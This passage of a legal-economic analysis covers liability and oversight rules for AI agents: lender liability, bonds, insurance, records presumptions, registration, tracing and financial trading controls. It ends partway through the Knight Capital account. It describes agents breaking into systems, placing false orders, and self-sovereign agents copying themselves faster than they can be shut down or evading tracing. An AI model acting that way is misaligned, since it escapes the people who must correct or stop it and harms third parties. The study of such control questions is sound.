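Lenders usually have money and can set conditions on their loans, which may be reasons to hold them liable. But the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995) that making lenders pay for all the harm a borrower causes can lead borrowers to take less care.

Suppose a company borrows $1m to run an agent. If nothing goes wrong, it earns $1.8m. If the agent causes an accident, outsiders lose $4m and the company has nothing left. The owner can reduce the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% by spending $30,000 of their own money, but the lender cannot see whether they do so. A lender that expects the owner to be careful, and wants only to break even, would ask for:

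with no lender liability: $1m ÷ 0.95 = $1.05m
with full lender liability: ($1m + 5% × $4m) ÷ 0.95 = $1.26m

The company can repay the lender only if there is no accident, so the lender must recover the cost of its liability from those repayments. Without lender liability, the owner keeps about $750,000 if there is no accident, and taking care is worth 5% of that, or about $37,000. With full liability, the owner keeps only about $540,000, so care is worth $27,000. That is less than care costs, so the owner takes the risk. A lender that foresaw this would charge even more, which would weaken the incentive further.

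Pitchford concluded that lenders should be liable for only part of the harm, but this result depends on his assumptions. Dieter Balkenborg showed in 2001 that it can reverse if the lender has enough bargaining power. Pitchford also assumed that the lender cannot observe how much care the owner takes. If a lender could check the agent's logs and demand repayment when the owner had skipped the tests, being liable would give it good reason to do so.

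American law once discouraged lenders from making such checks. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), a lender had financed a cloth-printing company that left toxic waste behind. A federal appeals court suggested that a lender could be liable for the clean-up if it was involved enough in the borrower's finances to be able to influence how the borrower handled waste. The judges hoped this would encourage lenders to investigate borrowers, but many lenders concluded that close involvement was dangerous. In a survey by the American Bankers Association, more than 60% of community banks reported turning away borrowers because of possible environmental liability, though the banks were campaigning to change the rule.

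Congress changed the law on lenders' liability for borrowers' pollution in 1996. A lender is now not liable if it only monitors the borrower, enforces the loan terms or requires a clean-up. It becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or the day-to-day running of the business.

A similar rule would suit AI agents. A lender could require a cap on order size and read monthly reports from the agent's logs without becoming liable. If the lender began choosing the agent's goals or approving its trades, it would be acting as a deployer and should be liable as one.

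Lenders are also sued for aiding wrongdoing, but these claims often fail. In *Fleites v. MindGeek* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed claims against the finance firm Colbeck Capital Management and related companies. The claimants sued over sexual abuse videos on websites owned by MindGeek, which Colbeck had helped finance. The court had already dismissed an earlier version of the claims against Colbeck.

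### Companies run by their agents

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its owners would have to register publicly, so a victim such as Hugging Face could find out whom to contact.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which an AI manager would use to sign contracts and payments. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100. Anything an agent did with a valid permission would count as the A-corp's own act, so the owners could not argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, as they might under the rules on employees.

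The proposal also aims to influence the agents directly. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any long-term goal, and paying damages would leave the A-corp with less money to spend. Arbel and his co-authors therefore expect capable agents to avoid harmful acts and to supervise other agents that use the A-corp's money.

The A-corp proposal might work for an agent that plans ahead and understands what a lawsuit would cost. It would have done little to stop Lobstar Wilde from giving away its tokens by mistake. It also leaves Shavell's problem unsolved, because an A-corp with $50,000 can lose no more than $50,000, whether a human or an AI manages it. The proposal relies on veil piercing to deal with owners who provide too little capital, but *Walkovszky* shows that veil piercing can be unreliable.

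Another difficulty is that, according to Arbel and his co-authors, the A-corp has legally "done nothing" without the certificate. An exchange could connect the false orders to the A-corp by requiring a certificate with every order, but an agent can break into a data supplier's computers without presenting one. The law would therefore also have to treat unsigned acts as the A-corp's whenever a victim could trace them to its agents.

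Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, would ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mainly for crime. But a ban would not help victims collect from an ordinary company that runs an agent with too little money. Requiring a large minimum amount of capital would help more, and the requirement could apply to both kinds of company.

### Stakes, bonds and insurance

*The Agent Economy* offers three ways to pay for the harm that agents do. The sponsor could be liable for everything, the agent could carry insurance, or the agent could deposit cryptocurrency as a stake that victims could claim. It proposes relying on sponsors at first and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes. One reason it gives for the shift is that fully liable sponsors would keep tight control of their agents and so limit what the agents can do, although potential victims would probably welcome that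 control.

A stake is simple to collect, but it has to be large enough. If the trading agent had staked $200,000, its victims would still have been at least $2.1m short, even if the stake had come from outside the company. The paper proposes requiring larger stakes from agents with bad reputations, but this would not help the victims of an agent's first accident. It also proposes letting agents use their reputation as collateral in some transactions. The risk of losing that reputation might discourage misconduct, but its loss would not compensate victims.

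A stake can improve care even if it doesn't cover the whole loss. In the example based on Shavell's analysis, the strictly liable company needed $2m at risk before spending $60,000 on precautions became worthwhile. It had $1.7m, so its owners would have needed to add slightly more than $300,000. Victims of an accident would still have lost almost $2m, but accidents would have become less common.

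Texas imposed a similar requirement on oil and gas companies. A small company could drill a well, take the profits and go bankrupt before paying to seal it. A 2001 law generally required operators to provide a bond or other financial security, with standard amounts ranging from $25,000 for up to ten wells to $250,000 for 100 or more. Under a bond, a guarantor must pay the state if the operator does not, which gives the guarantor a reason to charge risky operators more or refuse them.

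In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower used state data to follow companies as the requirement took effect. About 6% of producers left the industry at once. Small companies cut production and caused substantially less environmental harm, while larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production.

This is encouraging evidence for bonds, although AI agents are harder to assess than oil wells. An engineer can estimate the cost of sealing a well, but nobody knows the largest loss a trading agent could cause. Bonds could also exclude small companies with safe agents but little cash. A regulator could reduce this problem by basing the bond's size on the agent's permissions, so that an agent that only reads prices would need no bond.

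Insurance can cover larger losses than a small company could put up in cash. Suppose the law required the trading company to insure the full $4m. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the annual premium would be:

with the precautions: 2% × $4m = $80,000
without them: 5% × $4m = $200,000

If insured, the company would spend $60,000 on precautions to save $120,000 in premiums. But it would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because precautions and insurance together cost $140,000, while a strictly liable company with neither expects to pay only $85,000 a year in damages. This is the main reason to make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars.

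Shavell pointed out that the argument for compulsory insurance depends on whether the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. If it can't, it has to charge them the same. A fully insured company would then have no financial reason to take precautions, and compulsory insurance could increase the number of accidents.

Li, an actuary, writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents are hard for insurers to price because they leave little record of what they did and do not always behave the same way in the same situation. Li gives the example of an agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. An insurer would have to know how often this happens, but the same agent might handle the next thousand messages correctly.

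Some insurers have started to sell cover for AI anyway. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay for losses when an AI tool performs much worse than it did in its initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. Such audits could give insurers some of the information that Shavell's argument requires.

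Other insurers are withdrawing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies by using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. WR Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors' decisions. It would remove cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

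The broader exclusion matters more to victims who lose money, because general liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage. They would rarely cover a loss like the traders' $3m in any case. A deployer would need professional or cyber insurance, and even that might not cover the false orders if the insurer treated them as deliberate wrongdoing. A law that requires "liability insurance" without specifying that it must cover financial losses could therefore leave most victims of trading agents uncompensated.

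### Agents that pay for themselves

All these remedies are easier to enforce while someone is running the agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that could continue without anyone. They divide the path to independence into four levels. At the lowest, a human pays for the agent's computing and can end it by stopping payment. The agent reaches the next level when its expected income covers its costs:

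expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

At the third level, the agent rents new servers and copies itself faster than others can shut the copies down. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods and software when conditions change. Qu and colleagues do not think fully independent agents exist yet, but they expect them soon. Some agents may not need to earn much. A system that costs a dollar an hour to run needs $168 a week. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts.

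Who should pay for the harm depends partly on where the income goes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer, keep all their earnings in separate wallets, or keep separate wallets but send the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. A developer who collects that tax still profits from the agents, so there is a strong case for making the developer pay for the harm, even if the developer can no longer switch the agents off.

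Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds. Freezing them may be difficult because, as they point out, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain. A court would have to order others to act, such as the exchange where the agent trades or the issuer of a digital currency that can block particular accounts. Qu and colleagues would also preserve the liability of people who materially help to deploy the agent or benefit from it, especially if it lacks required safeguards. They recognise that making the agent a legal person could protect the humans who released it.

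An agent like this might have started with a gift like Andreessen's. If its creator disappeared, the donor might be the only person a victim could find. Holding the donor liable for that reason alone would be unfair, because a donor who did not design or release the agent could not have given it a shutdown mechanism. That excuse is much weaker for a donor who paid someone to release an agent that nobody could stop.

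Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes that if nobody can trace an agent running on rented servers to its original owner, the first person to gain access to it and take custody should own it. Where an agent costs more to capture than it is worth, a government or charity would pay a bounty for capturing it. Fagan is partly concerned that an agent whose owner nobody can identify could avoid tax and undercut businesses that pay it.

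Few people would capture an agent if they also inherited its debts. The law could let past victims claim the money in the agent's wallet and make the new owner liable only for harm after the capture. It would also need to stop thieves from taking an agent that still had an owner and pretending they could not trace the owner. Under the rule in English animal law, the last keeper would remain liable until someone captured the agent, but that would not help victims if the keeper had vanished.

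For these agents, a bond protects victims better than a right to sue, because the deployer has to provide the money before releasing the agent. Hosting companies and exchanges could refuse to serve an agent without a bond, although some abroad might serve it anyway. If the deployer disappeared, the bond could compensate victims and pay Fagan's bounty to whoever captured the agent.

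## Which rules reward deployers for keeping agents overseeable

A bond or an insurance policy gives victims money to collect, but they still have to find out whose agent caused the loss and what it did. A deployer that watches its agent and records its actions makes both easier to establish, and can sometimes stop the agent before it does harm. Yet under several of the rules discussed, a deployer would save money by watching less.

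### What makes an agent overseeable

An agent is overseeable if it leaves records of its actions, an outsider can trace it to a known person, a reviewer can understand what it did, and someone can stop it in time. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 actions before it knew whose agent had broken in. Pash knew that Lobstar Wilde was his agent, but he worked out why it had given away its tokens only after they were gone.

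Speed makes an agent harder to understand and stop. If a trading agent sends 2,000 orders in an eight-hour day, a reviewer who checks every order has about 14 seconds for each. A deployer can make the job manageable by using software to hold only unusual orders for review, but the software may miss a harmful pattern made up of ordinary ones.

### Giving up control to escape liability

A rule that makes people liable for an agent because they control it encourages them to give up control. An employer is responsible for workers whose "manner and means" of work it controls, and a lender may be liable if it takes over a borrower's management. If a court applied such tests literally to AI, a deployer that could cancel every order would be liable, while one that had released its agent with no way to stop it would not.

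Mukherjee and Chang find the same problem in American copyright law. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Vicarious liability for copying requires the "right and ability to supervise" it, and the user may not have had either over agents they didn't create. A user who had insisted on approving each new agent would have a weaker defence.

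*The Agent Economy* proposes agents that issue their own digital identities, hold their own wallets and pay for their own computing, independently of any human operator. One reason it gives is that people could not manually oversee millions of agents. That is a real difficulty, but a deployer could release such an agent and then truthfully argue that it had no power to stop the agent.

A legislature could remove this reward by making whoever releases an agent liable for it, whether or not they keep control, much as English law treats the last keeper of an abandoned animal. The law could treat whoever starts a copy of an agent as its keeper, so that a researcher who publishes free agent software isn't liable for every copy that strangers run.

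### Records that prove the victim's case

Strict liability does not depend on control, but it can discourage a deployer from keeping records. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a stranger a $1m loss. Oversight, including full records, would cut the chance to 1% and cost $20,000 a year. The expected annual cost to society is:

without oversight: 4% × $1m = $40,000
with oversight: 1% × $1m + $20,000 = $30,000

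Oversight therefore saves society $10,000 a year. Now suppose that victims can prove their case 30% of the time without the deployer's records and 90% of the time with them. Under strict liability, the deployer expects to pay:

without oversight: 4% × 30% × $1m = $12,000
with oversight: 1% × 90% × $1m + $20,000 = $29,000

A deployer that cares only about money will not oversee the agent, mainly because victims have only a 30% chance of making it pay when there are no records. If that chance stayed the same, the fall in accidents from oversight would save the deployer $9,000 in damages, which is less than the $20,000 cost of oversight. The records kept through oversight also raise victims' chances to 90%, which adds back $6,000 in damages and reduces the saving to $3,000.

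*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) identified this problem in how companies control human employees. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) then compared the liability rules that might solve it. It distinguishes preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder without affecting the company's chance of getting caught, from policing measures, which raise that chance. For a trading agent, a cap on order size is mainly preventive, while a detailed log is a policing measure.

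Strict liability works well for preventive measures. A company that expects to pay for all the harm will look for the cheapest way to avoid it, and the court doesn't need to know what that is. Policing measures, however, also increase the company's liability for the wrongs that still happen, so it has to weigh that increase against the wrongs they would deter.

In one of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities detect half of the wrongs. If *F* is the fine for each detected wrong, the company expects to pay:

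without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*
with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring

A higher fine makes monitoring even less attractive here. In the AI example, high enough damages would make oversight worthwhile for the deployer, because oversight does lower its liability a little, but they would have to exceed about $6.7m for a $1m loss.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate the danger with securities firms that record their brokers' calls. American prosecutors obtained evidence of alleged wrongdoing by the investment firm Princeton Newport from its own documents and recordings of its traders' calls. A log of everything a trading agent read and did could be just as useful to people suing its deployer.

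Employees may behave better simply because they expect someone to check, so a company could gain from announcing checks it never carries out, though Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees will often see through this. The comparison with employees is limited because oversight of an AI agent works mainly by letting someone correct or stop it. A deployer therefore gains little from announcing checks to the agent, but it could still mislead its customers or insurer about whether it carries them out.

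### Why negligence fails at the same point

Under negligence, good records can protect a deployer by showing that it was careful. If a court accepts that oversight meets the standard of reasonable care, a deployer that oversees its agent pays only the $20,000 cost of oversight. A careless deployer that skips oversight expects to pay only $12,000, because victims so often fail to prove their case. Oversight is therefore cheaper for the deployer under negligence than under strict liability, but it still costs $8,000 more than skipping it.

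Deployers also don't know how much oversight a court would require. Calo told Axios that claimants would probably have to prove negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and norms for reasonable practice are still emerging. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. It also describes California's lawsuit against the OpenAI Foundation, filed on 16 November 2026, which may test how much monitoring is enough. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

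Arlen and Kraakman think that even a poorly defined duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. This is a good argument for negligence liability where victims can find out that nobody was monitoring the agent, but a weaker one where they can't even show which agent caused the loss.

Keeper and employer rules are no better at rewarding deployers for keeping agents overseeable. A keeper rule based on actual knowledge rewards deployers for not reading their logs and for skipping tests. Even if keepers were liable for dangers they should have discovered, victims would still have to prove what the agent did, as they would under an employer rule.

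### Holding missing records against the deployer

Courts could instead presume that missing records would have supported the victim. Suppose that, as a result, 90% of claims against deployers without records succeed, the same proportion as with records. A deployer without oversight would then expect to pay:

4% × 90% × $1m = $36,000

With oversight, the deployer pays a total of $29,000 under strict liability and $20,000 under negligence, in both cases less than it would pay without oversight. A weaker presumption might be enough under negligence, where oversight saves the deployer money once more than 50% of claims against deployers without records succeed. Under strict liability the threshold is 72.5%, because a deployer with good records still has to pay for the accidents that happen despite oversight.

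English courts have long drawn similar conclusions. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Since the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a shipping company had breached its duty to measure the noise its crew worked in. The Court of Appeal held that judges should view a claimant's evidence generously when a defendant has made proof harder in this way.

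*Keefe* is the more useful precedent for AI agents, because the company had failed to create records rather than destroyed them. American federal courts are less willing to hold lost electronic records against a party. Under a rule in force since 2015, they can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule also covers only information that the party should have kept for a lawsuit, so it probably would not apply to a deployer that never switched on logging.

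A court can sometimes decide fault without records. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. It could do the same if an agent breaks into a supplier's computers. False orders are harder to judge without records because they can look like normal trading.

The main objection to a presumption is that it may punish a deployer for a gap in its records that it could not have avoided. A server may fail, and much of what happens inside a hosted model is visible only to its developer. The presumption should therefore cover only records the deployer could reasonably have kept, and the deployer should be able to rebut it with other evidence. Deployers might also save everything in a form nobody can use, which a court could prevent by treating unreadable logs as missing.

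A presumption also doesn't help a victim who hasn't found anyone to sue, or whose claim the law rejects altogether. The trading company would normally owe other traders nothing for carelessly distorting a price, so overseeing its orders for their benefit would cost it money without reducing the damages it owes.

For claims that require knowledge, such as deceit, a court could treat a manager as knowing whatever ordinary monitoring would have shown. The manager would then gain nothing by not reading the logs. But this rule would come close to treating carelessness as fraud, so it would be easier to defend for compensation than for criminal penalties.

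### Lower damages for deployers that monitor and report

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a combination of strict liability and a duty to monitor for most intentional misconduct. A company that carries out its monitoring duties pays a reduced penalty, but it still pays enough to cover the harm it causes. They calculate penalties by dividing the harm by the chance of having to pay for it. In the AI example, each successful claim would cost a deployer:

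with records: $1m ÷ 0.9 = $1.11m
without records: $1m ÷ 0.3 = $3.33m

The deployer's expected annual costs would then be $30,000 with oversight and $40,000 without it, the same as society's. The state could collect everything above the $1m loss so that victims don't receive more than they lost.

Small companies are again the problem. A company with $1.7m cannot pay a $3.33m award, so its expected cost without oversight falls from $40,000 to $20,400, and oversight no longer saves it money. A presumption from missing records avoids this problem because it makes an award more likely rather than larger. Courts would also find it hard to estimate how often victims succeed when the deployer has kept no records.

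A discount on ordinary damages is simpler but much weaker. Even if a deployer that oversaw its agent paid no damages, it would still spend $20,000 to avoid $12,000 in expected damages. The discount would also reduce the victim's compensation.

Deployers need a separate incentive to report harm, because by the time there is something to report, the harm has already happened. Suppose a deployer learns from its logs that its agent broke into a company's systems and caused $1m in losses, and there is a 30% chance that the victim will ever discover the break-in and win in court. The deployer would pay $1m if it reported the break-in, but only $300,000 on average if it stayed silent. For reporting to be less expensive, a deployer that stayed silent and lost in court would have to owe more than $3.33m in total.

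Since 1991, American federal sentencing guidelines have offered companies lower penalties for carrying out certain compliance duties. Arlen and Kraakman considered the guidelines flawed because they did not give companies proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

### Immunity after an audit

A legislature could also reassure deployers that their own checks will not hurt them. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had introduced some form of environmental audit privilege, which let companies keep their audit reports out of court. If a privilege covered an agent's records, victims would succeed 30% of the time whether or not the deployer kept records. Oversight would then cost the deployer $23,000 including damages, still more than $12,000.

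Arlen and Kraakman object that such a privilege also prevents the authorities from using the records against the employees responsible. With an AI agent, there may be no responsible employee, and the records may be the victim's only evidence. A narrower version, use immunity, would let the authorities use the records against employees but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust the authorities to ignore what they had learned.

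A safe harbour would go further by exempting deployers from liability if they passed an independent audit. If other deployers were strictly liable, the figures would be the same as under negligence, so the safe harbour would work only alongside something like a presumption from missing records. Deployers would have more certainty than under negligence because they would know in advance what they had to do. But the victims of audited agents would get nothing, even though those agents would still cause an expected $10,000 of harm each year.

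An audit can also go out of date when the deployer changes the model or gives the agent a new tool. The auditor may not be fully independent. Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies can withhold information from outside monitors or quietly persuade them to look less closely. A more limited safe harbour would protect an audited deployer from penalties but still require it to compensate victims.

### Registering agents and tracing them

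Registration could help victims who don't know whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each AI system to one or more identified legal persons, together with legal terms that a computer checks when the agent acts. Revoking the registration would end the agent's authority.

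They also warn that if lawmakers impose strict liability without such infrastructure, companies may avoid using agents because they cannot manage or insure the risk. The argument is persuasive for a company that can't tell which of its agents did what, but less so as a reason to delay compensation, since a company that finds the risk unmanageable can give its agents less access.

Voluntary registration, like voluntary record-keeping, is flawed because it makes the deployer easier to sue. If compulsory registration raised victims' success rate against deployers without records from 30% to 60%, those deployers would expect to pay $24,000. Oversight would then save money under negligence, where it costs $20,000, but not under strict liability, where it costs $29,000.

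Criminals will not register honestly, and an agent that issues its own identity may have no owner to name. Brokers, exchanges and hosting companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents, but doing so would also exclude some harmless ones.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents without a universal register. The victim sees what an agent did, and the company hosting its model (the vendor) has logs linked to a customer account, but neither can connect the two alone. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would place a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. The vendor would then search its logs from a short period for that marker and identify the account.

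Someone who wants to hide could filter out unusual codes. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use the content as the marker, such as a particular combination of a web page's subject, layout and style. An agent that ignored these features would struggle to do its task. In their tests, simple codes identified agents almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the content-based markers withstood attempts at evasion.

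The tracing method might have helped Hugging Face find OpenAI sooner, if the agent was still active and every vendor that might be hosting it had agreed to search. It does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. It also depends on the vendor's honesty, which is a problem if the vendor itself deployed the agent, as OpenAI had. It is still attractive because it doesn't rely on deployers volunteering, so it doesn't penalise those who do.

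The rules compare as follows, in expected annual cost to the deployer:

| Rule | Without oversight | With oversight | Does oversight pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for those who keep control | $0 | $29,000 | No |
| Keeper liability, if only oversight reveals the danger | $0 | $29,000 | No |
| Employer liability, or keeper liability for discoverable dangers | $12,000 | $29,000 | No |
| Negligence | $12,000 | $20,000 | No |
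| Strict liability with a presumption from missing records | $36,000 | $29,000 | Yes |
| Negligence with the same presumption | $36,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Damages adjusted for the chance of proof | $40,000 | $30,000 | Yes, if the deployer can pay $3.33m |
| Privilege for the deployer's records | $12,000 | $23,000 | No |
| Immunity after an audit | $12,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Negligence with compulsory registration | $24,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

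Negligence with a presumption rewards oversight most, but it leaves victims to bear all the losses that careful deployers cause. Strict liability with a presumption makes deployers pay for most of those losses, which also gives them a reason to consider whether the agent is worth running. It is therefore the better rule for protecting strangers such as the data supplier, although it rewards oversight less. If oversight cost $28,000, it would still benefit society but would cost the deployer more than it saved them.

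### Oversight for show

All these figures rest on the assumption that oversight makes accidents less likely. A deployer may instead only appear to provide oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer with authority to decide, the events that should make the reviewer step in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

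Even a real reviewer may approve almost everything, particularly with 14 seconds per order. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output "automation bias." A deployer could measure it by occasionally inserting a fake bad order and seeing whether the reviewer catches it. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A court could then give a deployer credit for its reviewers' results, which are harder to fake than a chart.

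A company may also use its reviewer as someone to blame. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) uses the shifting of risk between companies and the people who act for them to explain how corporate criminal law developed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

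In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that the driver was distracted by a phone and that Uber had supervised its backup drivers inadequately. A person who reviews a trading agent's orders, with a few seconds to judge each one and no authority to halt trading, has even less control than that driver had. The law should therefore treat the reviewer's mistakes as the deployer's, and stop the deployer from recovering the damages from the reviewer unless the reviewer acted deliberately.

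### The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires oversight directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Such systems must be able to record events automatically, under the European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of that provision. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to:

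- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep its logs for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). The log-keeping duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and financial institutions count as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*).

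These duties cover records, intelligibility and the power to stop an agent, but they do less to help a victim identify its owner. Six months is also a short time to keep evidence, since a German claimant, for example, usually has at least three years to sue.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Except for systems intended for public authorities, those already on the market by the new date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. A deployer that replaces its agent's model every few months might therefore bring the agent under the Act, depending on how much the design changes.

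Most market agents will fall outside these duties even then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, lists the eight categories in Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement but not trading or shopping. The closest category is access to essential services, which covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons or set their prices for life and health insurance (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). An agent that decides whether a person gets a loan would normally be high-risk, but one that assesses loans to companies would not be high-risk on that ground. Systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud are also exempt (William Fry, *High risk AI in financial services*).

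Part of this gap exists because Article 14 requires oversight to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention financial loss. The 2026 regulation names "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that check whether systems comply.

The gap also affects compensation. In *Keefe*, the court could hold the missing noise measurements against the shipping company because the company had a duty to take them. If the AI Act does not require a trading agent's deployer to keep logs, a court can hold missing logs against the deployer only if it finds that duty elsewhere, most likely in the separate rules on how trading firms control their systems.

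## What financial regulation already requires of automated trading

Banks and brokers ran automated trading programs long before AI agents existed, and some of those programs lost large sums within minutes. Regulators responded by placing duties on the firms that connect these programs to the market, because those firms can block a bad order before it executes. A regulator can penalise a firm for lacking controls even if no victim has come forward. The rules also require firms to keep some of the records that the AI Act does not require for trading agents.

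### Limits the customer cannot change

A stock exchange accepts orders only from its members, so most investors have to go through a broker. In the 2000s, some American brokers let customers with fast programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code. The industry called this "sponsored access", with the broker as the sponsor. If the broker did not check the orders first, it was called "naked access". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access with the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010.

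According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker with access to an exchange must have controls designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit fixed in advance;
- block orders that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates;
- ensure that the broker complies with its other regulatory duties.

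The broker must also document its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them, with a limited exception for customers that are brokers themselves. In 2014 Wedbush Securities admitted breaking the rule and paid a $2.44m penalty. It had let customers trade through platforms whose risk settings it did not control.

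The rule is easy to extend to AI agents because the broker does not have to understand a customer's program. Suppose the small trading company's broker caps it at $50,000 per order and $500,000 per day. If the agent misreads a news story and tries to buy $5m of shares, the broker's software rejects the order regardless of the agent's reasoning.

The limits are less useful against the false orders because each order may be small enough to pass. To catch them, the broker would have to notice the pattern of cancellations. The break-in would not go through the broker's systems.

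### Testing and the power to cancel everything

The EU's main rules are in Article 17 of MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018. They cover investment firms that let a program decide such things as the price, timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement. A technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, gives the details. A firm must:

- test a program before first using it and before any substantial update, away from the live market;
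- release it cautiously, with caps on the number of securities it trades and the size of its orders and positions;
- limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages sent to an exchange;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
- check its systems every year, including a test with twice the peak message traffic of the previous six months.

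The firm must also have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. To cancel the right orders, it must know which program, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each one. Firms that use high-frequency methods must keep detailed order records for five years, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. A court could therefore hold missing records against such a firm.

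An AI agent is harder to test than an ordinary trading program. It may respond differently to the same news each time, and a developer may update a hosted model after the firm has tested it. The firm could deal with the second problem by insisting on a fixed version.

Article 17 also leaves gaps. A company that trades only its own money through a broker often needs no authorisation as an investment firm if it has no direct electronic access to an exchange and does not use high-frequency methods. The small trading company might therefore escape the testing rules. Investment firms must vet the clients they give direct access to and set limits for them. But an ordinary trading app usually does not count as direct access, because its users cannot control the exact fraction of a second at which an order arrives.

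In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on AI-based trading systems. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, thinks the existing rules could cover some agents that choose an order's price, quantity or timing. She also thinks the first question in a lawsuit may be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including which version of the agent acted and which of the broker's controls applied.

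### How Knight Capital lost $460m in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that traded for itself and its customers, and its trades made up about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a function counted the shares already traded and stopped the small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

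In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS for a new type of retail trading on the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

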